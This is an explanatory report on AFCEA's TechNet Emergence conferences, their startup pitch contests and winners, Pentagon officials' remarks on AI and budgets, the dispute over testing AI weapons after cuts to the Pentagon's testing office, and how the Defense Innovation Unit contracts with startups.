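# AFCEA's TechNet Emergence Conference and Small Companies in Defense AI

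## What TechNet Emergence is and how its startup pitches worked

TechNet Emergence is a conference on new technology for defense and national security. AFCEA International, a US association for military communications and technology, held it in Reston, Virginia, in March 2024 and again in July 2025. Both editions lasted two days and brought together researchers, contractors, investors, startups, and officials from civilian agencies and the US Department of Defense. Both programs covered artificial intelligence and included a contest in which young companies had a few minutes each to describe their products to a panel of investors.

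AFCEA, the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association, is a nonprofit that began in 1946 and has individual and corporate members. It also has a network of regional chapters, according to GovEvents' *AFCEA International*, a profile on a site that lists government events. Conferences are a large part of its work, and many focus on one branch or command. AFCEA's *Events Catalog* (2026) includes WEST, a San Diego show for the Navy and its sister services, and TechNet Augusta, which AFCEA runs with help from the Army's Cyber Center of Excellence. AFCEA also publishes SIGNAL Media, which did most of the reporting on TechNet Emergence, so most accounts of the event come from its organizer.

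AFCEA organized TechNet Emergence around technologies instead of a military customer. Its *New Event Brings Government and Emerging Technology Together* (2024) argued that rival states and companies were seeking an advantage in eight fields and that the US government could not keep up in them without industry. AFCEA wanted the conference to address the need for a "national innovation strategy" as the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, prepared new investments. Duane Blackburn of MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, made a related argument in an interview excerpted in MITRE's *MeriTalk*. He said the transistor and the internet each arrived more or less alone, whereas several equally important technologies were now arriving together.

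The conference included startups because they develop some of this technology and often have no way to meet the officials who might use it. AFCEA's brochure for the first edition, *TechNet Emergence*, offered to connect government with the tech sector, including startups. It carried an endorsement from Heidi Shyu, then the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who wrote that the department had to keep working with private companies. AFCEA also had a commercial interest, since it used the brochure to sell exhibit tables and sponsorships, promising buyers exposure to research chiefs, policymakers and venture capitalists.

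### Primes, small businesses and "nontraditional" companies

In defense contracting, a prime contractor is a company, usually a large one, that holds a contract directly with the government and hires subcontractors for parts of the work. In conversation, "the primes" usually means the largest ones, such as Lockheed Martin. A small business is a company below the size limit that the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, sets for its industry. The agency measures size by number of employees in most kinds of manufacturing and by annual revenue in most services.

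Under federal law (10 U.S.C. 3014), a company of any size can be a "nontraditional defense contractor." It qualifies if it is not performing any Pentagon contract or subcontract subject to "full coverage" under the federal cost accounting standards, and has not performed one for at least a year before the Pentagon asks for offers. The standards prescribe how a contractor measures its costs and assigns them to its contracts. The burden of full coverage falls mainly on companies with a lot of work priced on the basis of cost.

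Small businesses are exempt from the standards, so in practice they are nontraditional too, but large companies can also qualify. For example, a software company with 50,000 employees that sells the Pentagon only commercial licenses at fixed prices would count as nontraditional whatever its revenue, because contracts of that kind are also exempt. The amount of Pentagon money that went to nontraditional contractors is therefore not a measure of how much went to small ones.

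The "valley of death" is the gap between a working prototype and a funded production contract. A startup can win money to build one device, show that it works, and then wait a year or more for a military buyer to get production into a budget. Many run out of cash while waiting. Private investment is one way to survive, which is one reason to put venture capitalists on a defense conference's program.

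### Two editions

The two programs differ more than their shared name suggests. The details below come from AFCEA's announcements and its printed schedules, the 2024 and 2025 editions of the *TechNet Emergence Show Guide*.

| | March 11–12, 2024 | July 15–16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | "Emerging": supply chain, data integrity, cybersecurity of connected devices, quantum computing. "Horizon": biotechnology, future telecommunications, AI, semiconductors and microelectronics | Advanced communications and immersive technology; trusted AI and autonomy; advanced computing and human-machine interfaces; cybersecurity and data management |
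| Main AI session | Two hours, in two parts | One hour |
| Companies pitching | 14 | 6 |
| Time for each pitch | Under five minutes | Four minutes |
| Winner | NanoBioFAB | Saltenna |

In 2024, AFCEA used "emerging" for technologies one to three years from full capability and "horizon" for those three to eight years away. It classed AI as horizon and quantum computing as emerging, which was odd even then, since ChatGPT had been public for more than a year. The experts at its quantum session were less hopeful about quantum computing. AFCEA (2024), in an index of SIGNAL's stories from the conference, summarizes their view as "still in the nascent stage," with quick developments to come.

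The 2025 edition dropped the timetable. Biotechnology, semiconductors and the supply chain were no longer headline subjects. AI had its own hour, titled "Securing American AI Dominance: Innovation, Autonomy, and Trust," and also featured in other sessions. The cybersecurity session was advertised as including AI-driven threat detection, and a keynote panel covered generative AI and hardware weaknesses.

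AFCEA had planned to hold this second edition earlier, on March 4–5, 2025, according to OrangeSlices AI's *AFCEA TechNet Emergence 2025*, a listing on a site about federal contracting. A later listing, OrangeSlices AI's *POSTPONED*, records a postponement on February 14, less than three weeks before the event was due to start, and gives no reason.

AFCEA's *TechNet Emergence 2025* names the Pentagon, MITRE and the NSF as supporters of that year's conference. The 2024 brochure lists only MITRE and the NSF, though SIGNAL's index also lists the Pentagon for that year. AFCEA did not say what the support consisted of. The support does not imply official endorsement of the companies that took part. CSIAC's *TechNet Emergence 2025*, a Pentagon information center's advertisement for the conference, includes the department's usual notice that a listing is not an endorsement. Government employees paid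 no registration fee in 2025, which is sensible because exhibitors come to meet them.

### Who could exhibit

AFCEA defined a startup fairly strictly, as an early-stage company that is funded by its founders or investors and "is developing and launching its first offering." Applicants for exhibit space in 2024 had to state whether they were a startup or an established company, and AFCEA's staff then reviewed each application and the company's website.

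AFCEA's screening rules for applicants were mostly about the product. It had to belong to one of the eight subjects and have the potential to make a real difference to a customer's mission. AFCEA accepted unfinished technology, including products in early testing or on advance sale. A prototype had to be the exhibitor's own work, which excluded companies that relabeled someone else's hardware, and the exhibitor had to declare that it knew of no intellectual property disputes. The rules did not limit a company's size or its existing government business.

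The 2025 exhibitors reflect that openness. AFCEA's *Exhibitors* describes eight organizations for that year, most of them companies already established in the government market. Two are MITRE and the NSF's seed fund, which offers startups up to $2 million each for research and development. The other six are companies that advertise products or services for government users, including Carahsoft, a large reseller of software to public agencies, and OPEX Systems, which describes itself as a decade old and focused on the Pentagon.

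### The pitch contests

The 2024 contest was split across two days. S. Tien Wong, the founder of Big Idea CONNECTpreneur, which helps young companies find capital and customers, first led a 45-minute discussion with three investors. Seven companies then pitched in the same room during a 75-minute session. Wong and eight other venture capitalists judged the contest, according to SIGNAL Media's *NanoBioFAB Takes Top Spot in Emerging Technology Competition with AI-driven Nano Sensors*. The awards came at the closing session on the second afternoon.

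NanoBioFAB, a small company from Frederick, Maryland, won with a system for detecting wound infections. Tiny sensors in the wound pick up the gases that bacteria release as an infection takes hold, and an AI model is used to identify infection from the pattern, so nobody has to open the dressing to look. Xiaonao Liu, the chief executive, told the judges that the model was highly accurate, but the published accounts of her pitch give no figure. She also said that NanoBioFAB already had a $3.3 million Pentagon contract and wanted $1 million from investors to expand.

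The judges' explanations show what the contest rewarded. Anitha Raj, president of ARAR Technology, praised the novelty of the sensors and their fit with wound care. Wong drew the lesson that companies raising money should say exactly what it is for and tie it to milestones. SIGNAL quoted neither of them on whether a military medic would use the device or which office would pay for it. NanoBioFAB finished ahead of EarthGrid, which has a faster way to dig tunnels; Hue Lens, which makes lenses to improve color vision; and BioSolution Designs, which makes tools for research on genetic therapy. Raj said those three had scored about the same.

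In 2025 AFCEA cut the contest to six companies and a single afternoon. A venture capital panel again came first, followed by a 90-minute slot for the pitches. At four minutes each, the six pitches would take less than half an hour. A session on national innovation strategy ran in the main ballroom for most of the pitch slot, so officials who attended it missed most of the startups.

Saltenna, then in McLean, Virginia, came first. It makes antennas that send signals along surfaces, for places where ordinary radio fails, such as underwater or inside metal structures. Space Phoenix of Baltimore, which wants to carry cargo to orbit and bring it back, came second. Its Project 100 is a plan to fly and return a spacecraft twice within 100 days, changing the payload between flights. RapidFlight of Manassas, Virginia, took third place with modular drones that a customer can adapt to a mission.

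The four judges whom AFCEA (2025) names for 2025 were investors from Systems Spirit, IronGate Capital Advisors, Virginia Venture Partners and Blu Venture Investors. They were mostly private investors, although Virginia Venture Partners invests on behalf of a nonprofit that the state created. Raj, a judge in 2024, was a technology executive who also helped to lead AFCEA's Technology Committee. None of the judges whom AFCEA identified came from a Pentagon buying office. Nobody on these panels could award a contract, whereas a company that pitches to the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that pays for military prototypes of commercial technology, may win one. AFCEA's *Saltenna, Space Phoenix, and RapidFlight Named Winners of Venture Capital Pitch Competition* (2025) lists the rewards as visibility, possible funding and partnerships, and further contact with AFCEA's network.

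Andrew Parlock, who runs Space Phoenix, one of the winners, told SIGNAL that he could show the prize to investors as a credential and that the conference put him before "a government audience that I just wouldn't otherwise get to." Brandon Smith, managing director of RapidFlight, another winner, said that fundraising was hard and that he welcomed approval from professionals.

Parlock's company fits the description of a startup with no way into defense work, but the other three fit it less well. NanoBioFAB had its $3.3 million contract before it pitched. RapidFlight (2024) had already announced an Air Force contract for an autonomous fixed-wing aircraft, worth up to $10 million a year. Saltenna's chief executive told the judges about research under several contracts and demonstrations for the Pentagon. So at least two of the four companies, and probably three, already had Pentagon contracts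 when they competed. That may be part of why they did well, since investors find it easier to back a defense startup that has a paying customer.

From the available accounts, AI appears to have been a minor presence among the contestants. AFCEA describes the products of only seven companies, the top four in 2024 and the top three in 2025. Of these, only NanoBioFAB describes its product as AI. RapidFlight's drones are a borderline case, because its Air Force contract called for autonomy but its pitch was about design and fast production. AFCEA (2024) names the other ten companies from 2024 but does not describe their products, so the true number of AI products may well be higher than one. Still, although the conference held a session on AI in both years, the first prizes went to a wound sensor and an antenna, and only the sensor relied on AI.

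### What the winners have raised since

The winners have received some money since their pitches, but no record ties any of it to the contest. NanoBioFAB's money came largely from public sources. TEDCO, Maryland's investment agency for technology companies, announced $200,000 for the company in January 2025 (TEDCO, 2025), $250,000 in June 2025 (TEDCO, 2025) and $200,000 in February 2026 (TEDCO, 2026). If these are separate investments, they total $650,000, less than the $1 million Liu had asked for in Reston.

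The company also has a second-phase contract from the Defense Health Agency under Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a federal program that funds research at small companies in phases. NanoBioFAB credits the award on a research poster about tests on wounds in pigs. The contract number is from fiscal year 2025, which began more than six months after the contest. Since the tests were on animals, the company with the best claim to be the conference's AI success was still developing its product for medics.

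Saltenna moved to Alexandria in August 2025 and had 20 employees the following spring, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria tech startup tackles wireless communications in ‘impossible’ conditions* (2026). Its chief operating officer told the local news site that the company had contracts with the Air Force, Army and Navy, but didn't give amounts. In July 2026 the company announced a first-phase SBIR contract from the Army, a new patent and an export classification that it needs for sales to allied governments, according to Marine Technology News' *Saltenna Celebrates Strong Q2 with Army SBIR Award, EAR Designation, New Patent*. A first-phase award normally pays for a feasibility study, not production.

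The largest sum is also the least certain. SignalBase's *Space Phoenix Systems Raises $7.5M Seed*, an item on a site that compiles funding news, reports that the 2025 runner-up raised $7.5 million in an early investment round. The item names no investors. It is also undated, so it is unclear whether the round came before or after the pitch.

On September 8, less than two months after the contest, Collins (2025) reported that the California drone maker AEVEX had bought assets and intellectual property from RapidFlight. The sale gave AEVEX, which says it has delivered more than 5,000 attack drones in three years, at least part of the technology that the judges liked in July. AEVEX said it wanted RapidFlight's aircraft designs and its methods for 3D-printing airframes close to the battlefield. It did not announce a price or say why RapidFlight was selling, so calling the sale a case of the "valley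 of death" would be a guess.

### Whether there will be a third edition

AFCEA's February 2026 catalog covers events through 2028 but does not list TechNet Emergence, even though it includes many conferences that have no fixed date yet. By May 2026, the GovEvents profile listed AFCEA events as far ahead as October 2027 and did not include TechNet Emergence either. AFCEA does not appear to have announced a new edition or said that the event is over. The first two editions were sixteen months apart, and by December 2026 almost seventeen months had passed since the second.

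## What speakers said about AI and about working with small companies

The Pentagon officials who spoke at the first TechNet Emergence, in March 2024, wanted to buy more from new companies and complained that the budget process made this difficult. Heidi Shyu, then the department's research chief, said that a two-year budget cycle and repeated continuing resolutions kept the department from prototyping and buying promising technology quickly, and that "the adversary doesn't have the same constraints," according to GovCIO Media's *DOD's Heidi Shyu Points to Joint Capabilities for AI Agility*.

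The cycle is long because Pentagon officials start planning a year's budget about two years before they can spend it. The services draft requests, the secretary's office reviews them, the White House sends the result to Congress, and Congress is supposed to pass it by October 1, when the fiscal year begins. The White House released its request for fiscal 2025 on the day of Shyu's talk, so an official who found a useful product in Reston would normally have had to aim for the 2026 budget. Congress did not finish that budget until early 2026, almost two years after the conference.

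A continuing resolution is a stopgap law that Congress passes when it misses the October deadline. It keeps funding at roughly the previous year's level and normally bars the Pentagon from starting new programs or raising production rates. The department had been funded by such laws for more than five months when Shyu spoke.

Prime contractors dislike these delays too, but they earn most of their money from work already under way, which a continuing resolution keeps funding. A startup's first production contract is usually a new start. Suppose a company with 20 employees spends $400,000 a month and has a prototype the Army likes. A six-month continuing resolution costs it $2.4 million before it has sold anything, and its investors must decide whether to cover a delay that has nothing to do with the product. A prime in the same position can move its engineers to another contract.

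Shyu suggested that small companies could reach the department through SBIR, its sister program STTR (for small companies that work with a research institution) and the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, which supported rapid prototyping. She also pointed to APFIT, which pays for first production runs and had funded 25 companies in two years. "We are a sticky customer," she told the audience, meaning that the department keeps buying from a company for a long time once it trusts the product. This loyalty to existing suppliers helps companies that already have contracts but makes it harder for others to get in. Shyu seemed to recognize this, and said the first step was "trying to figure out how to get to us."

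Radha Iyengar Plumb, then deputy under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, spoke the same day about funding work that has no obvious place in the budget. Her example was combined joint all-domain command and control (CJADC2), a network meant to link the sensors and commanders of all the services. The department had recently put a basic version into use, built from the work of 20 vendors. AFCEA's *CJADC2 Works But Consistent Funding Needed* quotes Plumb as saying that sustaining the network over time was "really hard in today's circumstances," though it worked and troops endorsed it. It did not fit neatly into existing or new programs, and it relied on nontraditional companies.

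Categories matter because Congress divides defense money into line items and keeps research, procurement and operations in separate accounts. Software that 20 companies keep updating belongs partly to all three. A prime contractor that builds a fighter jet has a budget line named for the jet and a program office that defends it every year. A startup that supplies one piece of a network may have no official responsible for requesting its funding. If the funding lapses, the startup may lose its only military customer, while the prime loses a small part of its sales. Plumb wanted Congress to give the department more flexibility, along with "a more creative acquisition process" that could handle a wider range of vendors.

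### The case for more AI

At the 2025 edition, Jeffrey Singleton, deputy assistant secretary of defense for science and technology futures, argued for using AI in fields where people might not expect it. His main example was advanced materials. He said the United States had fallen steadily behind its adversaries in this research over five years, and that recent trade tensions had exposed the weakness of its supply chains. New materials can take decades to develop, partly because laboratories have to make and test so many candidates. A model trained on known materials can predict which untried ones are worth making. Singleton thought AI and laboratory automation together could "dramatically shorten" development and help bring parts of the supply chain back to the United States.

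He made a similar case for biotechnology, according to AFCEA's *OUSD(R&E) Looking To Expand AI Implementation*. Defense researchers were feeding large amounts of biological data into models to detect sickness and predict rises in illness, and he hoped the same methods would yield ingredients for munitions. These uses would add to older ones, such as automated target recognition and uncrewed vehicles.

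Singleton said that partnerships should include "small business programs as well" as the big primes, but AFCEA reported no budget or specific program for this in its account of his talk. He also said that the models would need vast amounts of data and fast connections. This could be an obstacle for small companies because the government and its established contractors hold much of the relevant military data. A startup with a good model might still depend on one of them for training data.

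Erwin Gianchandani, the NSF's assistant director for technology, innovation and partnerships, said that as of July 2025 the NSF was investing about $800 million a year in AI, including research, infrastructure and training. Since 2019 it had funded 27 AI research institutes with more than half a billion dollars, or roughly $20 million each, and these involved more than 150 partner organizations. His argument in AFCEA's *The National Science Foundation's TIP Directorate Drives U.S. Innovation Strategy* is mostly about people. He thought the country had enough talent but too few certificate programs and short courses to prepare people for jobs in AI.

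Small defense companies get little revenue from this, but they do get published research to build on and, eventually, people to hire. The regional "Engines" that Gianchandani described at the 2024 conference are more relevant to startups because they bring companies, universities and local governments together around one industry, such as lithium in Nevada. The NSF gave ten regions $15 million each for the first two years and might spend $160 million on each over a decade, according to AFCEA's *A Look Into the NSF's New Directorate*. But Gianchandani stressed that the directorate's mission was wider than defense.

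Between the two conferences, AFCEA's Cyber Committee wrote a plan for the incoming administration, the *National Innovation Strategy* (2024). The *Strategy* recommends six main actions: more research funding for fields such as AI, closer partnerships between government and industry, regulation that can adapt to new technology, a National Innovation Council, high ethical standards, and American leadership abroad. The director of the White House science office would chair the council, which would look for rules that hold innovation back. One goal is to return the United States from third place to first in the Global Innovation Index, a ranking of national economies.

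The committee's most important proposals for small companies were simpler applications for federal grants and contracts, research hubs that support small businesses, and an investment fund to carry technology across the valley of death. The fund is a sensible answer to a real gap, but Congress would have to pay for it through the budget process that Shyu and Plumb had complained about. AFCEA also has an interest in the outcome, because its corporate members include companies that would compete for the extra spending.

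### The argument over testing

AFCEA's report on the 2025 AI session, whose title was about American dominance, is almost entirely about testing. Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor who directs the Mason Autonomy and Robotics Center and once flew F/A-18s for the Navy, called putting generative AI inside weapons "the dumbest idea I have ever heard." Generative models compose new text, images or instructions, and they sometimes hallucinate, or produce convincing falsehoods. Cummings objected to their use in any safety-critical system, especially after the government had cut the staff who could check them. According to AFCEA's *Industry and Academia Emphasize Vital Role of T&E*, she recalled that 36 fighter pilots died during three years of her Navy service, all because of problems that testing could have found.

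Cummings later made the argument more precise in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), which calls for a ban on using generative AI to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon, whether on board or from a distance, until researchers can model and predict hallucinations. Her objection doesn't apply to most of what Singleton praised, since target recognition usually relies on models that classify images. Testers can show such a model 10,000 labeled pictures and count its mistakes. A generative model can produce an almost unlimited range of outputs, so a good score on one set of prompts is weaker evidence of how it will perform on the next.

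Cummings wants even other kinds of AI tested in the physical world, and argues in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* that governments need dedicated test ranges, because a military that relies only on simulation could miss catastrophic faults.

Jane Pinelis, chief AI engineer of a branch of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, wanted the government to enforce policies requiring developers to test early, often and in a repeatable way. Early tests let developers fix a mistake before they build on it, and repeatable tests let them compare versions of a system fairly. She also asked for a place to store the results, and for tests that combine real equipment, people in simulators and fully simulated forces. Steven Meier, a technology executive on the panel, added that testers must understand the algorithms.

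The Pentagon's experts had already reached much the same view. In February 2025 they published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, which explains why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A small change in the input can alter the output, the model's workings may be opaque, and its behavior depends on its training data in complicated ways. Developers also change these systems so often that a month-old test result may no longer apply. The guidebook advises involving testers from the start to help avoid costly rework. It leaves a fuller treatment of generative AI to later editions.

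In December 2025, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, including involving testers earlier and running repeated rounds of tests. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

### How deep the cuts went

Cummings was right that the Pentagon had cut its testing staff. On May 27, 2025, seven weeks before the panel, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees how the services test major weapons under realistic conditions. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), limited the office to 30 civilian positions and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week. Hegseth called the eliminated functions redundant or not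 required by law and estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year.

The office had 126 authorized civilian positions before the order, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The unit-by-unit figures in GAO's appendix add up to only 89. The office lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of its civilian positions, depending on which starting figure is right.

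GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff told the auditors they had taken on more programs, or programs in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that one of the units Hegseth's reorganization eliminated had handled emerging technologies.

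GAO found that the number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs had finished testing and the Pentagon had canceled or merged others, so not all of that drop is due to the cuts.

Still, Cummings overstated her case if she meant that nobody in government could evaluate an AI weapon. The Army and the Air Force have their own test organizations, and the Pentagon office mostly oversees such testing. Her prediction that troops would die is also unconfirmed. As Scanlon points out, GAO identified a higher risk but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected fault.

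### The case for fielding AI faster

Hegseth gave the best reply to the panel in his January 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War, a name the Pentagon now also uses. He wrote that "speed wins" and that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the risks of imperfect alignment," meaning the chance that a model does not do quite what its users intend. A soldier who waits three years for a fully tested system spends those years with an older one, or with nothing, and the enemy may act before the new one arrives. Hegseth also wanted to give AI to operators, collect their feedback within days and send out updates.

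This argument is good for software whose mistakes users can notice and undo, such as a tool that drafts supply requests, but much weaker for weapons, where the worst failures may be rare and the first sign of a problem may be a death. Hegseth's plan would also make the testers' job harder. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and each new model makes the tests of the old one less informative. He also listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

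The board cannot waive tests that the law requires for major programs. But many newer projects use the "middle tier of acquisition," a faster route for prototypes and early fielding that falls outside the testing office's formal mandate. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 middle-tier projects, and its staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid some tests.

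Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's generative AI model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). It used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, not inside a missile. Whether Cummings's ban would cover this use depends on how much a model can help a commander before it is "directing" a weapon.

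### What has happened to the testing office since

The office has recovered a little, to 45 civilian positions by January 2026, 50% more than Hegseth's order had left it. Congress has also supported it. Capaccio reports in *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth* that in early 2026 House and Senate negotiators agreed on $336 million for Pentagon test activities, about $18 million more than the White House had requested. They also told Hegseth to report within two months on how he would meet the requirements for independent testing. By May the Pentagon had not submitted the report.

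Amy Henninger became director on March 23, 2026 (DOT&E, *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*). At her confirmation hearing, she had promised to press for automation wherever she could, though not at the expense of live testing (Defense One, *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants*, 2025). Automation may help a small staff get through more data, but it is less likely to replace the electronic warfare specialists the office now lacks.

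Outsiders have also found it harder to follow the office's work. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote that the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by July 31, 2026 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They added that the Pentagon had not yet carried out any of GAO's 13 recommendations from December. A separate Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

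### What testing costs a small company

For a small company, the main burdens of testing are engineers' time and waiting. The company has to document its training data, prepare a version for the testers, explain the failures and repeat much of this whenever the model changes. If the test needs a military range or classified data, it also has to wait for access. If all this occupied three engineers for six months, a prime contractor with thousands of engineers would hardly notice, but a startup with ten would lose almost a third of its technical staff for that time, perhaps before the product had earned anything.

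Testing protects the people who rely on the weapon. Warren and Norcross reminded Hegseth that Congress created the testing office in 1983 after scandals that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam and the Sergeant York air defense gun failing tests. Testing can also help the company. Unlike a prime, a startup has little record to sell on, so a good result from an independent tester may be the best evidence it can offer a buyer. Problems found in the early tests that Pinelis wants should also cost the least to fix, because the company has less to rebuild.

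Shrinking the Pentagon's testing office probably does little to reduce this burden. The weapon programs it oversees tend to be large and led by prime contractors, so a startup with a prototype would seldom deal with its staff. Most of a startup's testing demands come from the service that might buy its product.

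## How the Defense Innovation Unit and other programs buy from startups

DIU buys prototypes from the kind of company that TechNet Emergence hoped to attract, but no public record shows that DIU took part in the conference. AFCEA lists the Pentagon as a supporter but does not mention DIU. Both editions had one session on how small companies can win contracts, and AFCEA listed no DIU speakers for either session.

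The 2024 session, "Beyond SBIR/Bridging the Valley of Death," ran for an hour on the second afternoon, at the same time as the sessions on quantum computing and semiconductors. AFCEA's schedule lists a moderator, Nikhil Shenoy, and four speakers, without their employers. One speaker, Erick Page-Littleford, directed the SBIR and STTR office at the Small Business Administration, according to TechConnect World's *2024 Speakers*, a list from another conference. The others were Bill Nickerson, Ben Schrag and Vy Troung, one of whom may have worked for DIU.

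AFCEA's schedule lists no speakers for the 2025 session, "Acquisition Pathways – Innovation Beyond Large Primes." The 90-minute session overlapped for an hour with the keynote panel on generative AI and hardware weaknesses. AFCEA does not appear to have released slides or recordings from either session, so what small companies heard there is unknown.

DIU sends people to other conferences. Sarah Pearson, then its director of commercial engagement, was on a panel at Defense One's technology summit (Defense One, 2025). In September 2026 she told a National Defense Industrial Association conference about a contract that startups would soon be able to apply for.

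### From a problem statement to a contract

DIU opened in 2015 as an outreach office in Silicon Valley. A year later it introduced the commercial solutions opening (CSO), a competition that starts from a military problem instead of a detailed specification. The winner signs an other transaction (OT) agreement, which is exempt from most federal procurement rules. A company can therefore take the work without, for example, building an accounting system that only the government requires. The exemption also removes some of the oversight those rules provide.

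The process has five stages for a company. The details below come from GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) and a DIU officer's slides, *Accelerating Commercial Technology for National Security* (Olson, 2026).

| Stage | What the company provides | Expected time | Companies involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | Usually up to 5 pages or 15 slides | About 10 business days | 20 to more than 110 |
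| Pitch | A presentation to government evaluators | 60–90 days from here to award | 5–20 |
| Full proposal | A proposal and negotiated terms | Included in the 60–90 days | 1–5 |
| Prototype | A product for military users to try | 12–24 months | 1–5 |
| Production | The product in quantity | Not specified | 1–2 |

Vannevar Labs, an AI company in Palo Alto, has been through all five. Its software gathers public information, much of it in foreign languages, and uses machine learning to help analysts find patterns. The problem DIU posted in 2021 was that troops in the field had no way to use the growing mass of digital information in real time. According to Defense Innovation Unit's *Vannevar Labs — Real-time Information and Effects*, the department wanted commercial products that could analyze digital media and show trends and relationships "directly in support of operations and targeting."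 The companies could decide how to do that.

DIU received 39 short proposals and selected Vannevar, according to *DIU's Real Time Information Effects Program Moves to Production* (Defense Innovation Unit, 2024). DIU chooses among proposals together with the military office that has the problem, in this case part of the Air Force. They can make several awards to try different approaches. In a project to link government and commercial satellite networks, 132 proposals led to nine agreements.

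Most companies fail at the first stage. In fiscal 2024 DIU received 2,436 proposals and awarded 81 prototype contracts, about one for every 30 proposals. Those figures come from *Prepared Remarks by Douglas A. Beck*, the May 2025 testimony of DIU's then director, which has the wrong year on its cover. Competition had grown since fiscal 2023, when the average solicitation drew 54 proposals, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's annual report. Beck's figures imply an average of about 90 in fiscal 2024. A company that fails at this stage loses only the time it took to write a few pages.

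The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that between fiscal years 2016 and 2023, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) took an average of about 172 days from receiving a proposal to awarding an agreement. It missed its 90-day goal 85% of the time. A startup that spends $400,000 a month would spend about $1.1 million during the extra 82 days. DIU officials told GAO that they were keeping the target as an ideal and did not expect to reach it soon. DIU nevertheless tells companies on its website that it is "often awarding within 60-90 days."

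### From the prototype to production

The government had committed $51.3 million to Vannevar's prototype agreement by the end of fiscal 2023, more than ten times DIU's average award. Four agreements in another AI project, Harmonious Rook, totaled $8.3 million. The companies in that project used commercial data to detect deliberate disruption of satellite navigation, and officials said three of the four prototypes were supporting military operations by November 2024.

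If a company won its prototype agreement in a competition and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can buy the product without holding a second competition, though it doesn't have to buy anything. DIU writes a "success memo," which other government offices can also use to order the product. Skipping the second competition is probably the most valuable part of the process for a startup, because a prime contractor cannot wait for the prototype to work and then underbid the startup.

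Vannevar received its production agreement in November 2024. By then its user group had grown to 14 organizations, including intelligence agencies and allies. The agreement had a ceiling, the most the government may spend, of $99 million, but Vannevar Labs (2024) said that the government committed only $16 million at signing. A startup that hires people based on a ceiling is therefore taking a risk.

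GAO dates the end of the prototype work to 2023, which would put the production award at least ten months later. Vannevar may have had paid work in between. HigherGov's *HQ00342190024*, a contract database entry, shows that the government extended the prototype agreement's possible end date to July 2025. A company without such an extension would have had to cover the wait from its own funds.

### Why a startup needs a military customer

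DIU's partners in the military services and other agencies supplied more than 90% of the money for its prototype agreements through fiscal 2023. A startup with an excellent product can therefore fail to win an agreement if no military office has both the problem the product solves and some money to address it.

DIU took on Vannevar's project partly because the military partner had already planned money for production in its future budgets. Before Vannevar built anything, the partner had therefore dealt with the two-year budget cycle that Shyu complained about in Reston. A startup cannot budget this money itself, but it can ask before applying whether the military partner has done so.

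Two companies successfully completed prototypes of small underwater drones for the Navy in 2019. One received a production contract in 2023, but the other still had none when that fiscal year ended. DIU officials told GAO that a working prototype may not reach production because the program office cannot secure long-term funding.

Congress tried to shorten this wait in fiscal 2024 by giving DIU about $589 million to help get technology into use and more freedom to move money during the year. Beck testified that DIU put $15 million into small drones for Army companies, which are units of up to 200 soldiers. The Army went from idea to first deliveries in six months, compared with two to five years under the middle-tier route, but it still had to find money for later years in its own budget. Beck asked Congress to give the services similar flexibility, since nobody can know two or three years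 ahead which software they will want to buy.

### Getting software approved

Software also needs an "authority to operate" before it can run on a military network. To grant one, an official has to accept the security risk. That official is usually not the one who wanted the product, and one service may not accept another's approval. A startup can therefore have a signed agreement and a working prototype that the intended users are not allowed to install.

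Beck called the rules "onerous." DIU worked with the Pentagon's chief information officer on a guide, released in May 2024, meant to simplify the process by getting offices to rely on each other's security reviews. The problem remained two years later, when Owen West, Beck's successor, told the same House subcommittee that new technologies "get mired" in these approvals and in getting access to classified facilities and testing (West (2026), in *Prepared Remarks by Owen West*).

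DIU's current answer is the Bridge Program, which it launched in August 2026 under Pearson (Edwards (2026), in *Defense Innovation Unit Unveils Bridge Program*). One part deals with facility clearances, which companies need for classified work. A company normally needs a government sponsor to get a clearance, but without a clearance it may be unable to hear what the military wants. Under Pearson's plan, DIU would give selected startups a low-cost prototype contract in return for information such as a product roadmap (Vincent (2026), in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). DIU would then hold a clearance on the startup's behalf, probably for more than a year, if the Pentagon's security agency approved the company.

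That agency's chief operating officer, Blake Moore, said it was already clearing such companies five to six times faster. It now works on requirements for people and buildings at the same time instead of one after the other, and uses AI to sort cases. He was not quoted on how many days the process takes, so it is hard to say how long a startup would still wait.

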